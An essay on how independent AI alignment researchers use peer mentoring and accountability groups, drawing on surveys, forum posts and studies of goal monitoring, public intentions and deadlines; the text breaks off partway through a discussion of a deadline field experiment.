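# Peer mentoring and accountability groups among independent alignment researchers

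## Why do independent alignment researchers form peer groups?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as intended. Much of it happens in companies, universities and non-profit institutes, where junior researchers have supervisors. Independent alignment researchers work outside any organisation that supervises their research. They live on grants or savings, or fit the research around another job.

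Some independent researchers support each other through peer mentoring and accountability groups. In peer mentoring, they advise each other on research and careers. In an accountability group, two or more people tell each other their goals and report in scheduled check-ins, by call or in writing, whether they met them. Participants in both are peers, meaning they have roughly the same research experience and no authority over each other's work.

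Researchers work independently for different reasons. Some are doctoral students whose main project is unrelated to alignment. Some have an agenda that no existing institution wants to pursue, some want part-time hours, and some can't find a position. Others may be between fixed-term positions. MATS is a programme in which newcomers do research under experienced mentors for about three months. It followed up 18 former fellows five months after their extensions and found that a third were doing independent research.

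Whatever the reason, they go without a supervisor, and a supervisor does at least five jobs:

- choosing the direction, which includes telling someone to drop a project that is going nowhere
- technical help, from a bug in the training code to a gap in a proof
- criticism of plans and drafts, early enough to change them
- deadlines, or at least the knowledge that someone will ask how it went
- a reference that other people trust

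A sixth need is companionship. Colleagues provide it more than a boss does, but independent researchers lose it at the same time as the other five.

Peer groups mainly aim to provide deadlines, criticism and company. How much technical help they can give depends on who is in the group. Giving direction is harder, because choosing a problem well takes research taste, the ability to judge in advance which problems and approaches are worth the time. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that research taste was perhaps the most essential and most elusive skill. Peers can usefully question each other's choice of problem, but they are all still developing research taste, which is why many of them also want senior feedback, meaning judgement on a plan or result from someone with a substantial research record in the area.

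Peer groups are least able to help with references. The same interviews found that the strongest hiring signal is a recommendation from someone who has worked directly with the candidate and whose judgement the employer already knows how to interpret. Generic academic praise counts for little. A peer who has spent six months on a project with the candidate knows their work, but the employer usually doesn't know how to interpret that peer's judgement. Peers can, however, produce work together that can be judged on its own merits. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* (2026) is an independent researcher's account of getting a first AI security paper into a workshop, with one other independent collaborator and after eight months of work. It argues that acceptance by reviewers brings credibility, and that the workshop is then a place to meet possible mentors. This route to a reference is slow, but it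 doesn't require knowing anyone at the start.

### How unsupported research tends to go

In 2022, a doctoral student described what he thought was the default course of an independent alignment project. He had been doing independent research alongside his degree for about a year and was about to take six months off to do AI safety research full-time. In his account, someone excited about alignment has an idea and writes a grant proposal. The funder approves it because it looks plausible to someone with general knowledge of the field. The work starts well, then hits obstacles that prove bigger than they first looked. The researcher cuts the scope to get around them, finds the smaller project still too ambitious, and narrows it to one subquestion. By then the grant is nearly gone. The researcher publishes an unfinished write-up, gets some friendly comments, feels dissatisfied and moves on to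 other things.

Several of the supervisor's jobs go undone in that story. Nobody who knew the problem well read the plan before the money arrived. Nobody helped with the first obstacle or pointed out that others had met it too. The scope did shrink, as it often should, but late, and the only deadline was the date the money ran out.

His explanation is that almost everything that improves independent research takes deliberate effort from the researcher. A doctoral programme or research team comes with people who ask for a plan and read it. An independent researcher has to write the plan unprompted and then find a reader, which can feel frightening to someone who isn't established in the field. He thought many people don't realise they are allowed to ask.

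So his advice is mostly about how researchers can build the missing structure themselves. Before starting, he suggests writing two or three pages on the project's goal, why it would matter, the concrete steps and how it relates to existing work, then asking a more senior person whether it is worthwhile and small enough for one person. Researchers who share an idea too early get comments they could have come up with alone, while those who wait too long may work for weeks on a plan that a reader could have seen would fail. He also recommends looking for collaborators, for anything from a short monthly call to working closely together, and assuming that it is up to the researcher to find them.

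For accountability, he proposes deciding at the outset to publish a post that answers the research question, even if the answer is a list of things that didn't work. This comes close to a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes a plan harder to abandon later. But a private decision to publish can be broken without consequence. Telling another person who will ask about it in two weeks adds a little pressure to follow through, and accountability groups rely mostly on that pressure.

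This account of the default path is one researcher's guess, based on his own work and on conversations with many people who were considering independent research. He had no count of projects, and his own experience had been good. The account also lacks a comparison group. Supervised doctoral projects shrink and overrun too, so we can't tell how much of the trouble comes from lacking a supervisor and how much from research being hard. The account is most useful as a list of the places where a second person might have helped.

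A former software engineer reported that he spent most of 2022 on the theoretical question of what optimisation is, without a research partner, a mentor or anyone he regularly talked to about the work. He thought he was missing quick sanity checks, new ideas and news of opportunities. When he explained his results, people found no serious fault in them, but nobody said they could use them. At the end of the year he still could not tell whether the project was worth several more months.

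He did find something that increased his working hours. He has a lifelong attention problem, and he paid graduate students the minimum wage to sit beside him while they did their own computer work, a technique known as body-doubling. About a fifth of the time went on talking his problems through with them. I̶t̶ 

The sitters needed no knowledge of alignment for this to work, so people who can't offer expert judgement can still meet a researcher's need for company.

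The other report comes from someone who tried independent alignment research for two months on a grant in 2023. He worked at home for the first month and at a desk in a local office for the second. The office made a large difference. He took real breaks there, had people to complain to when he was stuck, and got quick comments on his work. At home, nobody could tell him whether he had done enough for the day, and he warned that a day off might bring guilt. This is one person's experience over two months, and some of the improvement may have come from the first month's practice.

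### What the surveys record

Surveys show how common these complaints are, though none covers independent alignment researchers alone. During the pandemic, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people into the field, asked people what would make them more efficient. Some wanted to do research with someone, preferably someone more experienced, or to have a community to work with. Others wanted to feel part of a group of like-minded people, or wanted a way to overcome trouble getting things done. The list of responses does not include how many people expressed each wish.

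For a 2024 survey of AI safety people in Australia and New Zealand, the organiser first held 35 interviews of about an hour each and grouped what he heard into 15 barriers, adding two common signs of poor mental health. He then asked 37 people how far each barrier had held them back, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Twenty-one of the 37 did or wanted to do technical work, 13 were in governance and policy, and three were in movement building.

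| Barrier | Technical | Governance | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of mentorship | 3.30 | 2.62 | 3.03 |
| Lack of quality feedback | 2.50 | 1.23 | 2.08 |
| Lack of collaborators | 2.10 | 1.69 | 2.06 |

Technical respondents rated lack of mentorship highest of the 15 barriers, ahead of the lack of well-paid local jobs (2.81). The technical and governance groups differed most on feedback.

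Of the 36 people who answered a question about loneliness, 26 had felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing an AI safety career, including 14 who had felt this way often or always. Among technical respondents, 15 of 20 had felt this way at least sometimes.

The sample supports only limited conclusions. Twenty of the 37 respondents did not yet work in AI safety but hoped to, so "lack of mentorship" may partly mean that nobody had given them a way into the field. The region is also far from the field's main centres, which probably raises the scores for needs that involve contact with others. With about twenty technical answers, the 0.4-point gap between feedback and collaborators would disappear if eight people had scored feedback one step lower. The 1.2-point gap between mentorship and collaborators is more robust. These respondents missed having someone to learn from considerably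 more than having someone to work beside, which is a problem for peer groups because they supply the latter.

People may misjudge what they lack. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* estimates that an invested collaborator can provide about 80% of the calibration a mentor would, but this is one author's impression. The same author reports that of roughly a dozen friends who took an introductory AI safety course, very few went on to publish peer-reviewed technical work, and those who gave up on research blamed the lack of mentorship and guidance.

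A newer survey focuses on psychological strain rather than access. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, described it in a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. His team asked people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes about the psychological difficulties of their work, and got between 60 and 110 answers per question. The median respondent ticked six difficulties from a list. Trouble switching off from work was the most common, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome at 60% and burnout at 59%. About 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, and 52% said the difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately.

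In that survey, 32% reported loneliness or isolation. This is not evidence of improvement on the Australian and New Zealand figures, because ticking a current difficulty on a list is a stricter test than having "sometimes" felt lonely. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) notes that the newer sample is also self-selected and extends well beyond AI safety.

That essay, by someone who spent the summer of 2026 at a residency in an office shared by many AI safety organisations, complicates the case for more company. It describes some people there as isolated and others as unable to get away from the subject. Colleagues discussed it over lunch, and housemates and guests at evening events worked on it too. One resident who already had trouble separating work from private life burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Another weekly call about alignment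 may do little to help someone in that position.

In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, makataomu (2026) writes for people early in their careers in regions with little access to AI safety networks, and describes repeatedly mistaking signs of poor mental health for failures of discipline or productivity. An accountability group could easily make the same mistake, because its members mostly see whether the others met their goals.

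### The main forms of group

Advice to newcomers now tends to favour working with others. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) sums up a round of conversations at a conference in Oxford with one adviser's suggestion: "Do things. Ideally with other people." The reason given is that newcomers need to revise their views as fast as possible, and other people give them opportunities to do so. How many opportunities they get depends on the kind of group.

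The simplest peer group is a pair of researchers who hold a regular call in which each says what they did and what they will do next. They may also stay on the line and work in silence. A check-in group does the same with a handful of people, often in writing. Members of either don't need to understand one another's research in depth, so an interpretability researcher (someone who studies the inner workings of AI models) can hold a theorist to a deadline.

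In a critique group, members circulate a research plan or draft and the others look for what is wrong with it, as in the remote writing group that Richard Möhn organised for alignment researchers. The readers have to know enough to find the faults. A reading group discusses agreed texts, and is sometimes the continuation of a cohort, a set of people who started and finished a course together. It gives members a shared vocabulary and a deadline for the reading, but it need not involve anyone's own project.

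Members of a research group work on a shared question and co-author the result. This arrangement offers the most technical help but requires the most agreement about what is worth doing. Such groups sometimes include a near-peer, someone one or two steps ahead who still remembers making beginner's mistakes, such as a recent graduate of a training programme.

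## How do researchers find partners, and how alike should they be?

A researcher with no colleagues can look for partners by posting a request on a forum, going through a list of existing groups, or getting to know others on a course or programme.

### Open calls

Mack Gallagher was 20 and packing meat in a town of 15,000 people when he posted a request for a research partner on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. He wanted someone as frightened as he was of "foom", a sudden runaway growth in an AI system's abilities. He wrote that he had no technical background and needed regular contact with people who shared his beliefs and fear to keep working. He wanted the partner to have a day job unrelated to AI and to dislike high-status discussion of AI risk. Ideally, they would be aged 15 to 25 and never have attended a prestigious university. He didn't name a research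 topic, a skill or a number of hours.

About three years later, posting as Lorec, he reported that he had met some great people but they "never got much of anywhere". He had also started a chat server for discussing ways to avert disaster from AI. He counted that as a failure too, because its members weren't connected to any network and so nothing came of their ideas. In *Project Adequate* (November 2024), he was looking again, this time for cofounders and funders.

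His criteria may have been part of the problem. Someone without contacts or training who looks for partners who also lack them will probably end up in a group that has neither. But most early research projects fail anyway, and a better-connected partner might never have answered him.

*Announcing AI safety Mentors and Mentees* (2022) launched a programme that paired newcomers with more experienced people. One commenter, who was doing alignment research full-time and alone, wanted a much looser arrangement of regular conversations with others in the field, anything from an hour of mentoring a week in a shared office to a 15-minute video call every few weeks. The commenter reported being comfortable generating ideas, still learning some basic mathematics, and more interested in theory than in machine learning experiments. The organisers replied that they could arrange this through the programme.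 Nobody else took up the request in the thread, though anyone interested could have written privately.

Gallagher described the kind of person he wanted without specifying the work. The commenter didn't ask for a particular kind of person, and proposed a conversation short enough that a stranger could agree to it without much thought. The commenter's approach seems the better way to get a first meeting, although neither case shows that it leads to a lasting partnership.

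### Lists and cohorts

Directories save people from writing a request. AISafety.com's page of *In-person AI safety communities* lists each group's platform, activity level and focus. Some groups advertise for members, as the AI Safety Accountability Programme did in *Join ASAP*. Directories go out of date, though. One independent researcher in London asked on a forum for people to co-work and exchange feedback with, and someone suggested a directory. Its invitation link to the London group's chat had expired, and the researcher couldn't get in until someone told the directory's team. Newcomers who join a group still have to find a partner within it.

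Joining a cohort makes it easier to find partners. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) describes a small paid programme in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are. Its organiser took on four fellows and set up a chat server for them. Without being told to, people began scheduling meetings to read papers and textbooks together. The organiser hadn't matched them, but they already knew each other's interests.

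Other programmes do the matching themselves. The organisers of *Mentorship in AGI Safety (MAGIS)*, a 2024 pilot, planned to pair mentors with mentees by the background and goals each reported. In the *Epoch and FRI Mentorship Program Summer 2023*, which trained people in forecasting AI progress, mentees worked in pairs under a mentor. Lens Academy, which teaches AI safety online, also assigns pairs.

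Finding partners through acquaintances favours people who are already well connected. In the Mentors and Mentees pilot, most mentors and mentees had found each other through personal connections, such as a conference or a local group. The organisers thought this was unfair, so they opened application forms to everyone. Forms reach more people, but someone then has to match the applicants.

### Topic

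Partners who work on the same topic already know the literature, can spot technical mistakes, and may be able to write something together. The Dovetail organiser let his four fellows choose the projects that interested them most, and each chose a different one. As a result, they collaborated less, and he had trouble following their work, which made him less useful to them. The weekly group meetings didn't fix this, because they were mostly check-ins and too brief for anyone to follow the details. He later thought some fellows would have been just as happy on another project, so he could have put more people on the same one. He also wished he had asked them to present their projects to each other after a few weeks.

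Partners who share a topic can also share blind spots. If they learned the subject from the same blog posts, they may accept the same shaky assumption without noticing it. In *Solving Key Alignment Problems Group*, Smith invited people to work together on one specific topic and planned to post the group's conclusions on the forum each week. Outsiders could then point out faulty assumptions and dead ends, provided they read the posts.

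Richard Möhn's writing group shows that people working on different topics can still help one another. Möhn reported that one of its two remaining members was working on impact measures, which score how much an AI system's actions disturb its surroundings. The other was working on iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training AI systems, over repeated rounds, to imitate a person who has AI help. They spent their meetings explaining their research to each other. An outsider asks about steps that a specialist would take for granted, and Möhn found such questions good for exposing holes in his own understanding.

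The right amount of overlap depends on what the partners plan to do. Co-authors need a lot, people practising explanations need some common vocabulary, and people writing silently together need no shared topic. *Join my AI Safety Writing Group* (2026) proposes a two-hour call, with about an hour of silent writing followed by an hour of sharing and feedback, and welcomes essays, novels and poetry.

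### Skill

People at a similar level can read at the same pace, and no one has to spend the meeting teaching. They may also find it easier to admit confusion. In *Technical AI Alignment Study Group*, Eric K (2022) looked for people to join him in working through a list of recommended textbooks, ideally one a month. He was willing to form a new group for each book, and to let a group go more slowly if its members needed longer to understand the material or had less time available.

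If both partners get stuck at the same point, however, they have nobody to ask. Some evidence from business suggests that people gain from meeting better-performing peers, which would favour a partner who is slightly ahead. But the gap can be too wide. The Dovetail organiser turned down some applicants because their mathematics was too weak, and others because their mathematics or career was too advanced for him to help them.

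"Level" is a crude measure. The commenter who was still learning basic mathematics was comfortable coming up with ideas, and expected that a partner from machine learning might do some of the teaching. Two people can have about the same research experience, and so count as peers, while knowing quite different things. This difference in knowledge is probably the most useful kind, because the partners can take turns advising each other from one conversation to the next.

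### Seriousness and hours

It probably matters most that partners are alike in how much time they commit. If one works on a project 30 hours a week and the other manages two, the second will have little to report on their calls. In the Mentors and Mentees pilot, which had five mentors and 10 to 15 mentees, all the mentors agreed that the arrangement made sense only for people who could consistently give it at least five hours a week. The threshold may be different for peers, but a peer who never has anything to report would run into much the same problem.

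It is safer to judge a partner's commitment from the first few weeks than from the hours they put on an application form. Most mentees in the pilot were paid, at a default of $30 an hour, and the organisers came to think this had led some to overstate how much time they could commit. They attributed this to ordinary overoptimism and made the programme unpaid by default. The Dovetail fellows earned $25 an hour and could choose their hours, and they worked fewer hours in total than the organiser had planned for.

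A strict requirement also leaves fewer potential partners. Eric K wanted progress reports twice a day, with counts of pages read and practice questions solved. Nobody commented on his post, though he had asked for replies by private message. Equal commitment can also do harm, since two people who both work too much are unlikely to tell each other to stop.

### What happened when the Air Force Academy engineered its groups

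If a programme knows which combinations help people, it could try to build the ideal group. Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy*, tested this idea at the United States Air Force Academy. First-year students there belong to squadrons, with about 30 first-years in each. They live in adjacent rooms, eat and study together, and have little chance to mix with other squadrons that year. All first-years also take the same required courses and exams, which makes their grades easy to compare.

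For years the academy had assigned students to squadrons roughly at random. Carrell and colleagues used the records to see which students' grades depended on which peers. Students in the lowest third by predicted grades did better when more of their squadron had high scores on the verbal part of the SAT, the American university entrance test. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of such peers was associated with a gain of about 0.05 grade points.

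The researchers then randomly split the classes that entered in 2007 and 2008 in half. One half went into squadrons in the usual way. For the other half, an algorithm gave the weakest students as many peers with high verbal scores as possible. This moved many middling students out, so some squadrons contained mostly strong and weak students, and others contained mostly middling ones.

The table shows how first-year grades in the engineered half differed from those in the usual squadrons, in grade points.

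| Predicted grades | Expected difference | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Highest third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The students the academy wanted to help did slightly worse, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but chance is a poor explanation for the gap between forecast and result. When the researchers simulated the experiment 1,000 times assuming their forecast was right, the estimate was negative only 39 times. The old pattern also held in the half of the class that the academy had assigned as usual.

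Who spent time with whom seems to have changed, with the weak students in the engineered squadrons mostly forming their own circles. The researchers later asked students to name their first-year study partners and friends. If these weak students had chosen friends at random from their squadron, the share of their friends with high verbal scores would have been 11 percentage points higher than in the usual squadrons, but it was only 0.4 points higher. They also chose other weak students as study partners more often than the squadron's make-up could explain.

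This explanation is uncertain because only about a quarter of the students gave usable answers to the survey. Carrell and colleagues also couldn't rule out a related explanation, that middling students are important in helping weaker ones and the algorithm had separated the two groups. Past records hadn't indicated a problem. Weak students assigned by chance to squadrons split between strong and weak students had, if anything, done slightly better than average.

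*The Man of System* (2013), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed the result as a setback for people who treat others as means. The experiment is stronger evidence against fine-tuning the mix of people in a group than against assigning groups at all, because the academy assigned the comparison squadrons too, and weak students there did fine. An organiser who notices that beginners did well alongside experienced people, and then builds groups of only those two kinds, is assuming that they will keep talking to each other as before.

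Independent alignment researchers work in a very different setting. Cadets couldn't leave their squadron, so they avoided someone by eating and studying with other people. A volunteer can stop coming, which might make a bad match fail faster. On the other hand, people who sign up for a peer group usually want the contact, and might seek out the stronger members whom the cadets avoided. A squadron of thirty can also split into cliques, which a pair can't do. And the academy measured grades on common exams, for which alignment research has no equivalent. We therefore can't infer anything about alignment groups from the size of the effect, but the study still gives organisers a reason to check whether the people they match talk to each other.

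### Trying it out

Potential partners can find out whether they suit each other by agreeing to a trial. In *Looking for remote writing partners (for AI alignment research)*, Möhn proposed a weekly video call with 15 minutes per member. Someone who worked on agent foundations asked what level of knowledge he was looking for. Möhn answered that he would get together with anyone and see how it worked out, and that if differences in knowledge or topic caused problems, "we call it quits". He said he couldn't set stricter criteria because he had no experience with writing groups.

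The group grew to four members and then fell to two. Möhn concluded that the meetings were useful for some people but not others. He kept inviting people who were unsure about joining, and promised that the group would respect a decision to leave. Similarly, someone who answered Smith's call wanted to come once or twice before deciding.

A trial tests the guesses about hours, level and topic in a few calls. It also makes leaving less awkward, since nobody has committed to continuing. Its length should depend on the work. Two or three calls are probably enough to find out whether someone turns up and asks useful questions. Partners who hope to produce research together will need longer to find out whether they can, since the Dovetail organiser found that just getting people up to speed took about three months.

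## Do check-ins and shared deadlines get more work finished?

A check-in has four steps:

1. Set a goal with a date, worded so that another person could mark it as done or not done.
2. On that date, report which it was before explaining anything.
3. If the answer is "not done", give the reason.
4. Use the reason to set the next goal.

Two people can do this in ten minutes on a call, or in a few lines of a shared document. The first step takes the most care, because research rarely divides into obvious units. *Setting Goals* (University of Illinois, 2023) acknowledges that research progress is fluid and suggests counting the steps someone has started or finished on a project, or the time they have put in.

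### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a language model track whether a subject is singular or plural. She picks GPT-2 small, an old model with 144 attention heads, which move information from one word to another. She uses a method called activation patching. She runs the model on a sentence about "the key" and on the same sentence about "the keys", copies one head's activity from the first run into the second, and checks whether this changes how likely the model is to predict "is" rather than "are".

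Suppose a researcher's first attempt at a weekly goal is "make progress on the agreement experiment". She can say she met it whatever she does that week, because even reading two papers or tidying the code counts as progress. Her accountability partner has nothing to check and can't tell if she is stuck.

A better version is "By noon on Friday, patch all 144 heads on 200 sentence pairs, and post the chart in our shared document with two sentences on what I think it shows." Her partner can check this by opening the document. The goal is also within her control, because a chart showing no pattern counts as done. "Find the head that handles agreement" would be just as easy to check, but she could do everything right and still miss it, because there may be no such head.

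On Friday she reports that she missed her goal. She ran 40 pairs, but the chart looks like noise because she had been copying activity into the wrong positions. GPT-2 reads text in fragments called tokens, and some plurals split into more tokens than their singulars. Her next goal is to rewrite 20 pairs so that their token lengths match and rerun them by Tuesday. If she had lost the week to a job application, she could have kept the old goal and moved the date. A new date would not have helped if she had avoided the experiment because she no longer believed in it, and the partners should then have talked about the plan.

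A goal in hours is fairer when nobody can predict what a week's work will produce, but someone who logs hours may well work longer without finishing more experiments. In a review of experiments, *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016) found that monitoring a behaviour, such as snacking, changed the behaviour by 0.79 standard deviations but had no reliable effect on outcomes such as weight. Monitoring the outcome improved it by 0.62 standard deviations but did not reliably change any particular behaviour.

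### Why a check-in might help

If people who hold check-ins finish more, one of several possible explanations is that reporting makes them notice their own progress. People often avoid this, and Harkin and colleagues point out that few of us check our bank balance or energy use without a prompt. They describe an experiment in which dieters tasted chocolates. Those who left their wrappers on the table ate fewer than those who dropped them into a half-full bin, presumably because they could see how many they had eaten. If noticing progress is the whole explanation, a private log should work as well as a partner.

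Another explanation is that people work harder when they expect someone to ask about their progress. This requires a second person, but almost anyone can fill that role, since they only need to open the shared document on Friday and see whether the chart is there.

Or the partner may help when the researcher is stuck. Someone who had met the token problem before could have saved her most of a week. Even a partner who can't solve it may know who can. With a fixed date, the researcher also has to admit she is stuck while the problem is still small.

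What people should do depends on which explanation is right. If recording progress is enough, a diary would do and takes less time than a weekly call. If check-ins work because someone asks about progress, a partner's reliability matters most, but if they work because the partner helps solve problems, knowledge matters more.

### What current groups do

*Reflections on Lens Academy* is one participant's account of a six-week introductory course built around a single book. The organisers paired participants for the whole course, and each week partners checked that they had both done the reading and were ready for the group discussion. They didn't teach or assess each other. The participant had expected the pairing to be a minor detail but found it surprisingly effective, because it was easier to stay disciplined when someone else expected them to arrive prepared.

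That fits the idea that the asking itself helps. But the course also had weekly discussions, written exercises, an AI tutor and a busy group chat, any of which might have kept someone reading. A chapter is also much easier to mark as done than an experiment.

*Join my AI Safety Writing Group* proposed in April 2026 that members write together on a weekly or fortnightly call. The first hour would be silent, with the stated aim of "using social pressure to encourage you to do the thing", though members could leave their cameras off. Afterwards, they could ask for comments on specific parts of their writing. This format gives members a regular hour to write without having to set goals or admit to missing them, but it does less to help them work between calls.

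Effective Accountability asked for even less commitment. Damin, one of its organisers, advertised open weekly meetings for people looking for jobs or working on their own projects, including research. Meetings lasted under an hour and followed a loose structure, with time to stay and chat afterwards. Anyone could drop in, and nobody had to speak. Such a group is easy to join, but the others may not notice when someone who promised a draft doesn't return. The organisers later noted that they were not running the public group for the time being.

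Jordan proposed a group with a fixed end, based on a research method that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls learning by writing. Each member would choose a question and work on it for four weeks, with a weekly group call of about an hour for feedback and help with obstacles. In Karnofsky's method, the writer reads only a little before defending a premature answer in writing, then lists its weaknesses, reads up on one subquestion, and revises the answer or changes sides. The writer repeats this many times before showing a draft to others. Jordan, who wanted to write about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, called the format a first guess. The format gives members something concrete to bring each week, and the calls offer help as well as pressure.

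Members can also check in in writing. The AI Safety Accountability Programme planned short updates about once a fortnight, alongside optional calls, and members of the research group Aether keep daily notes. None of these groups has compared its members' output with that of similar people working alone, so evidence of an effect has to come from other settings.

### Monitoring and reporting progress

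Harkin and colleagues pooled 138 experiments with almost 20,000 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a programme that prompted them to monitor their progress towards a goal, or to a comparison group that monitored it less, differently or not at all. On average, the programmes improved goal attainment by 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person in a programme did better than about 66% of the comparison group.

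The true effect may be smaller. Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, and when Harkin and colleagues applied a standard correction for this, the effect fell to 0.19, which would put the typical person ahead of about 58% of the comparison group. They thought this correction was too large, because the method can underestimate effects when results vary as much as these did. The studies with at least 35 people in each condition showed an effect of 0.33. Better-designed studies also tended to find smaller effects.

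The most relevant result for accountability groups is that monitoring progress had a larger effect on goal attainment when other people saw the information. The effect was 0.19 when people monitored their progress in private, 0.47 when they reported it to someone else, and 0.55 when they did the monitoring in public, for example by stepping on the scales in a weight-loss class. The effect was also larger when people wrote the information down (0.43) than when they kept no record (0.29).

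Monitoring one's progress seems to help a little, and reporting it to someone seems to help more. The evidence for the added benefit of reporting is weaker, because it comes from comparing different studies. The experiments randomly assigned people to monitor their progress or not, but generally didn't randomly assign them to report it or keep it private. Programmes that asked for reports may have differed in other ways. Some sent the reports to people who replied with advice, and Harkin and colleagues found larger effects when a programme included feedback. Part of the apparent benefit of reporting could therefore come from the help people received. Harkin and colleagues called for experiments that directly compare reported and unreported monitoring.

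Alignment research also differs greatly from what these experiments measured. The goals that Harkin and colleagues analysed separately were all about health. The effect was 0.59 for physical activity, 0.30 for weight, and practically zero for the use of healthcare services. Someone with high blood pressure has a meter, a target number and a fairly good idea of what would lower it. An independent researcher usually has no equivalent of these. The effect varies so much even among health goals that nobody can say how large it would be for research, but monitoring would probably help at least a little with the routine parts, such as running experiments and writing them up.

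Monitoring can also backfire. Harkin and colleagues mention a trial in which people who used a meter to track their sun exposure spent longer in the sun and burned more than people without one. A researcher who logs 30 hours by Thursday might similarly decide they have done enough for the week.

### The study behind the popular claim

Advice on accountability partners often relies on one study by Gail Matthews, a psychologist at Dominican University of California. She began it after finding that a much-quoted Yale or Harvard study had never taken place. That study had supposedly shown that the 3% of graduates with written goals later out-earned everyone else. According to *Goals Research Summary* (Matthews, 2020), she recruited 267 people from businesses and professional networks and randomly assigned them to five groups. Each person chose goals for the next four weeks. Some planned to write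 a book chapter or finish a strategic plan, which are closer to research than health tasks such as measuring blood pressure. At the end, participants rated how far they had achieved their goals.

| What participants did | Mean achievement rating |
|---|---|
| Thought about their goals | 4.28 |
| Wrote their goals down | 6.08 |
| Also wrote down the actions they would take | 5.08 |
| Also sent the goals and actions to a supportive friend | 6.41 |
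| Also sent the friend weekly progress reports | 7.60 |

The group that sent progress reports did significantly better than each of the other groups. Sending a progress report is very close to a check-in, so the result looks encouraging.

Matthews's study has serious weaknesses. Only 149 of the 267 people finished, and Matthews doesn't report how many left each group. People who are failing at their goals may be quicker to drop out if they have to tell a friend about it every week, and that alone would raise the average of those who remained. The participants also rated themselves, and someone who has spent a month telling a friend about their progress may want to believe it went well. Finally, the researchers sent weekly reminders only to the progress-report group, and a reminder that somebody is following your goal could help even without a friend.

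The middle rows are also odd, because people who wrote down their goals and planned actions rated themselves a point lower than people who wrote down only their goals. Planning the actions may have made them judge themselves more strictly, or differences of about a point may be partly noise. If they are noise, the 1.2-point gap between sending progress reports and only telling a friend is less convincing.

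The university's repository entry, Matthews (2015), presents the work as a talk, and the summary gives neither the size of each group nor the spread of the ratings. In *Do These 3 Things and Increase Your Chances of Achieving Your Goals*, a post on a training company's blog, Witt (2018) told readers that the research could raise their chances of success from 43% to 76%. These figures look like the average ratings of 4.28 and 7.6 turned into percentages, but the ratings measure how much people achieved, not their probability of success.

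### When telling people makes things worse

In Matthews's study, people who sent a friend their goals and planned actions rated their achievement significantly higher than people who wrote theirs down but kept them private. But Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues found in *When Intentions Go Public* (2009) that announcing an intention can reduce the work people put into it.

In one study, 49 psychology students wrote down two things they intended to do for their studies in the coming week. The experimenter read half of the students' pages and told the other students that the page had been included by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, the students whose intentions she had read reported acting on them on an average of 1.9 days, compared with 2.7 days for the others.

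The next study measured behaviour directly. Law students who intended to make the best use of educational opportunities could work on practice cases for up to 45 minutes, plus time to finish the case they were on. They stopped about four minutes sooner if the experimenter had looked at their stated intention and asked about it. In a third study, with psychology students, the effect appeared only in those strongly committed to becoming clinical psychologists. These students watched a training video for 28 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their intention to watch such videos, and for 39 minutes if she hadn't. Weakly committed students watched for about 31 minutes either way.

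Gollwitzer and colleagues explain this by suggesting that someone who wants to become a lawyer can feel more like one by studying law, but also by telling other people that they intend to. Telling people gives them some of the satisfaction in advance, so they have less reason to do the work. In the last study, 24 law students reported how much they felt like a jurist at that moment, and those who had just told a small group their plans felt closer to being one.

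This should worry people who are trying to become alignment researchers. Most are strongly committed to an identity they don't yet fully have, and saying something like "I'm going to write a paper on deceptive models" might make them feel like researchers.

The studies were small, however. The comparison between the strongly committed students involved only 13 people, and two of the main results only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The person who noticed an intention was a stranger who gave no sign of wanting to hear how it turned out, whereas a check-in partner comes back the following week. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggested that the effect might disappear if people stated how often or how well they would do something, so that the audience could check. They did not test this, but it favours "200 sentence pairs by Friday" over "I want to get serious about interpretability".

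Together with the findings on reporting, the studies suggest that partners should spend more of the call on what they did last week than on what they hope to do. If someone enjoys describing their research agenda every week but never has results to show, the group may be rewarding them for describing plans rather than for finishing work.

### Do deadlines help by themselves?

A check-in also sets a deadline. For years, the standard evidence that deadlines help was Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002). In their laboratory study, people proofread three deliberately tedious texts over three weeks, earning 10 cents for each error they found and losing a dollar for each day they were late. Some had one deadline at the end, some had evenly spaced deadlines that the experimenters imposed, and some could set their own. Those with imposed deadlines did best,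 and those with only the final deadline did worst. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people recognise their tendency to procrastinate and will accept deadlines that carry penalties to control it, but don't set them as well as someone else could.

This would be a strong argument for letting a partner choose the dates. Later evidence undermines it.

For *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2020) paid students at New York University to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words. One group had a week to do a single list for $20, and another had two weeks to do up to three lists for $15 each. Anyone who missed a deadline lost the payment for that list. The table shows the share of lists that students completed.

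| | Final deadline only | Imposed intermediate deadlines | Option to set own deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 45.6% | not tested | 57.1% |
| Three lists | 47.0% | 40.6% | 36.8% |

Students who could set their own deadlines completed significantly fewer lists than those who had only the final deadline when there were three lists, but the difference could easily be chance when there was only one. Still, between a third and three-fifths set a deadline for the first list, depending on the session, and those who did tended to describe themselves as less conscientious.

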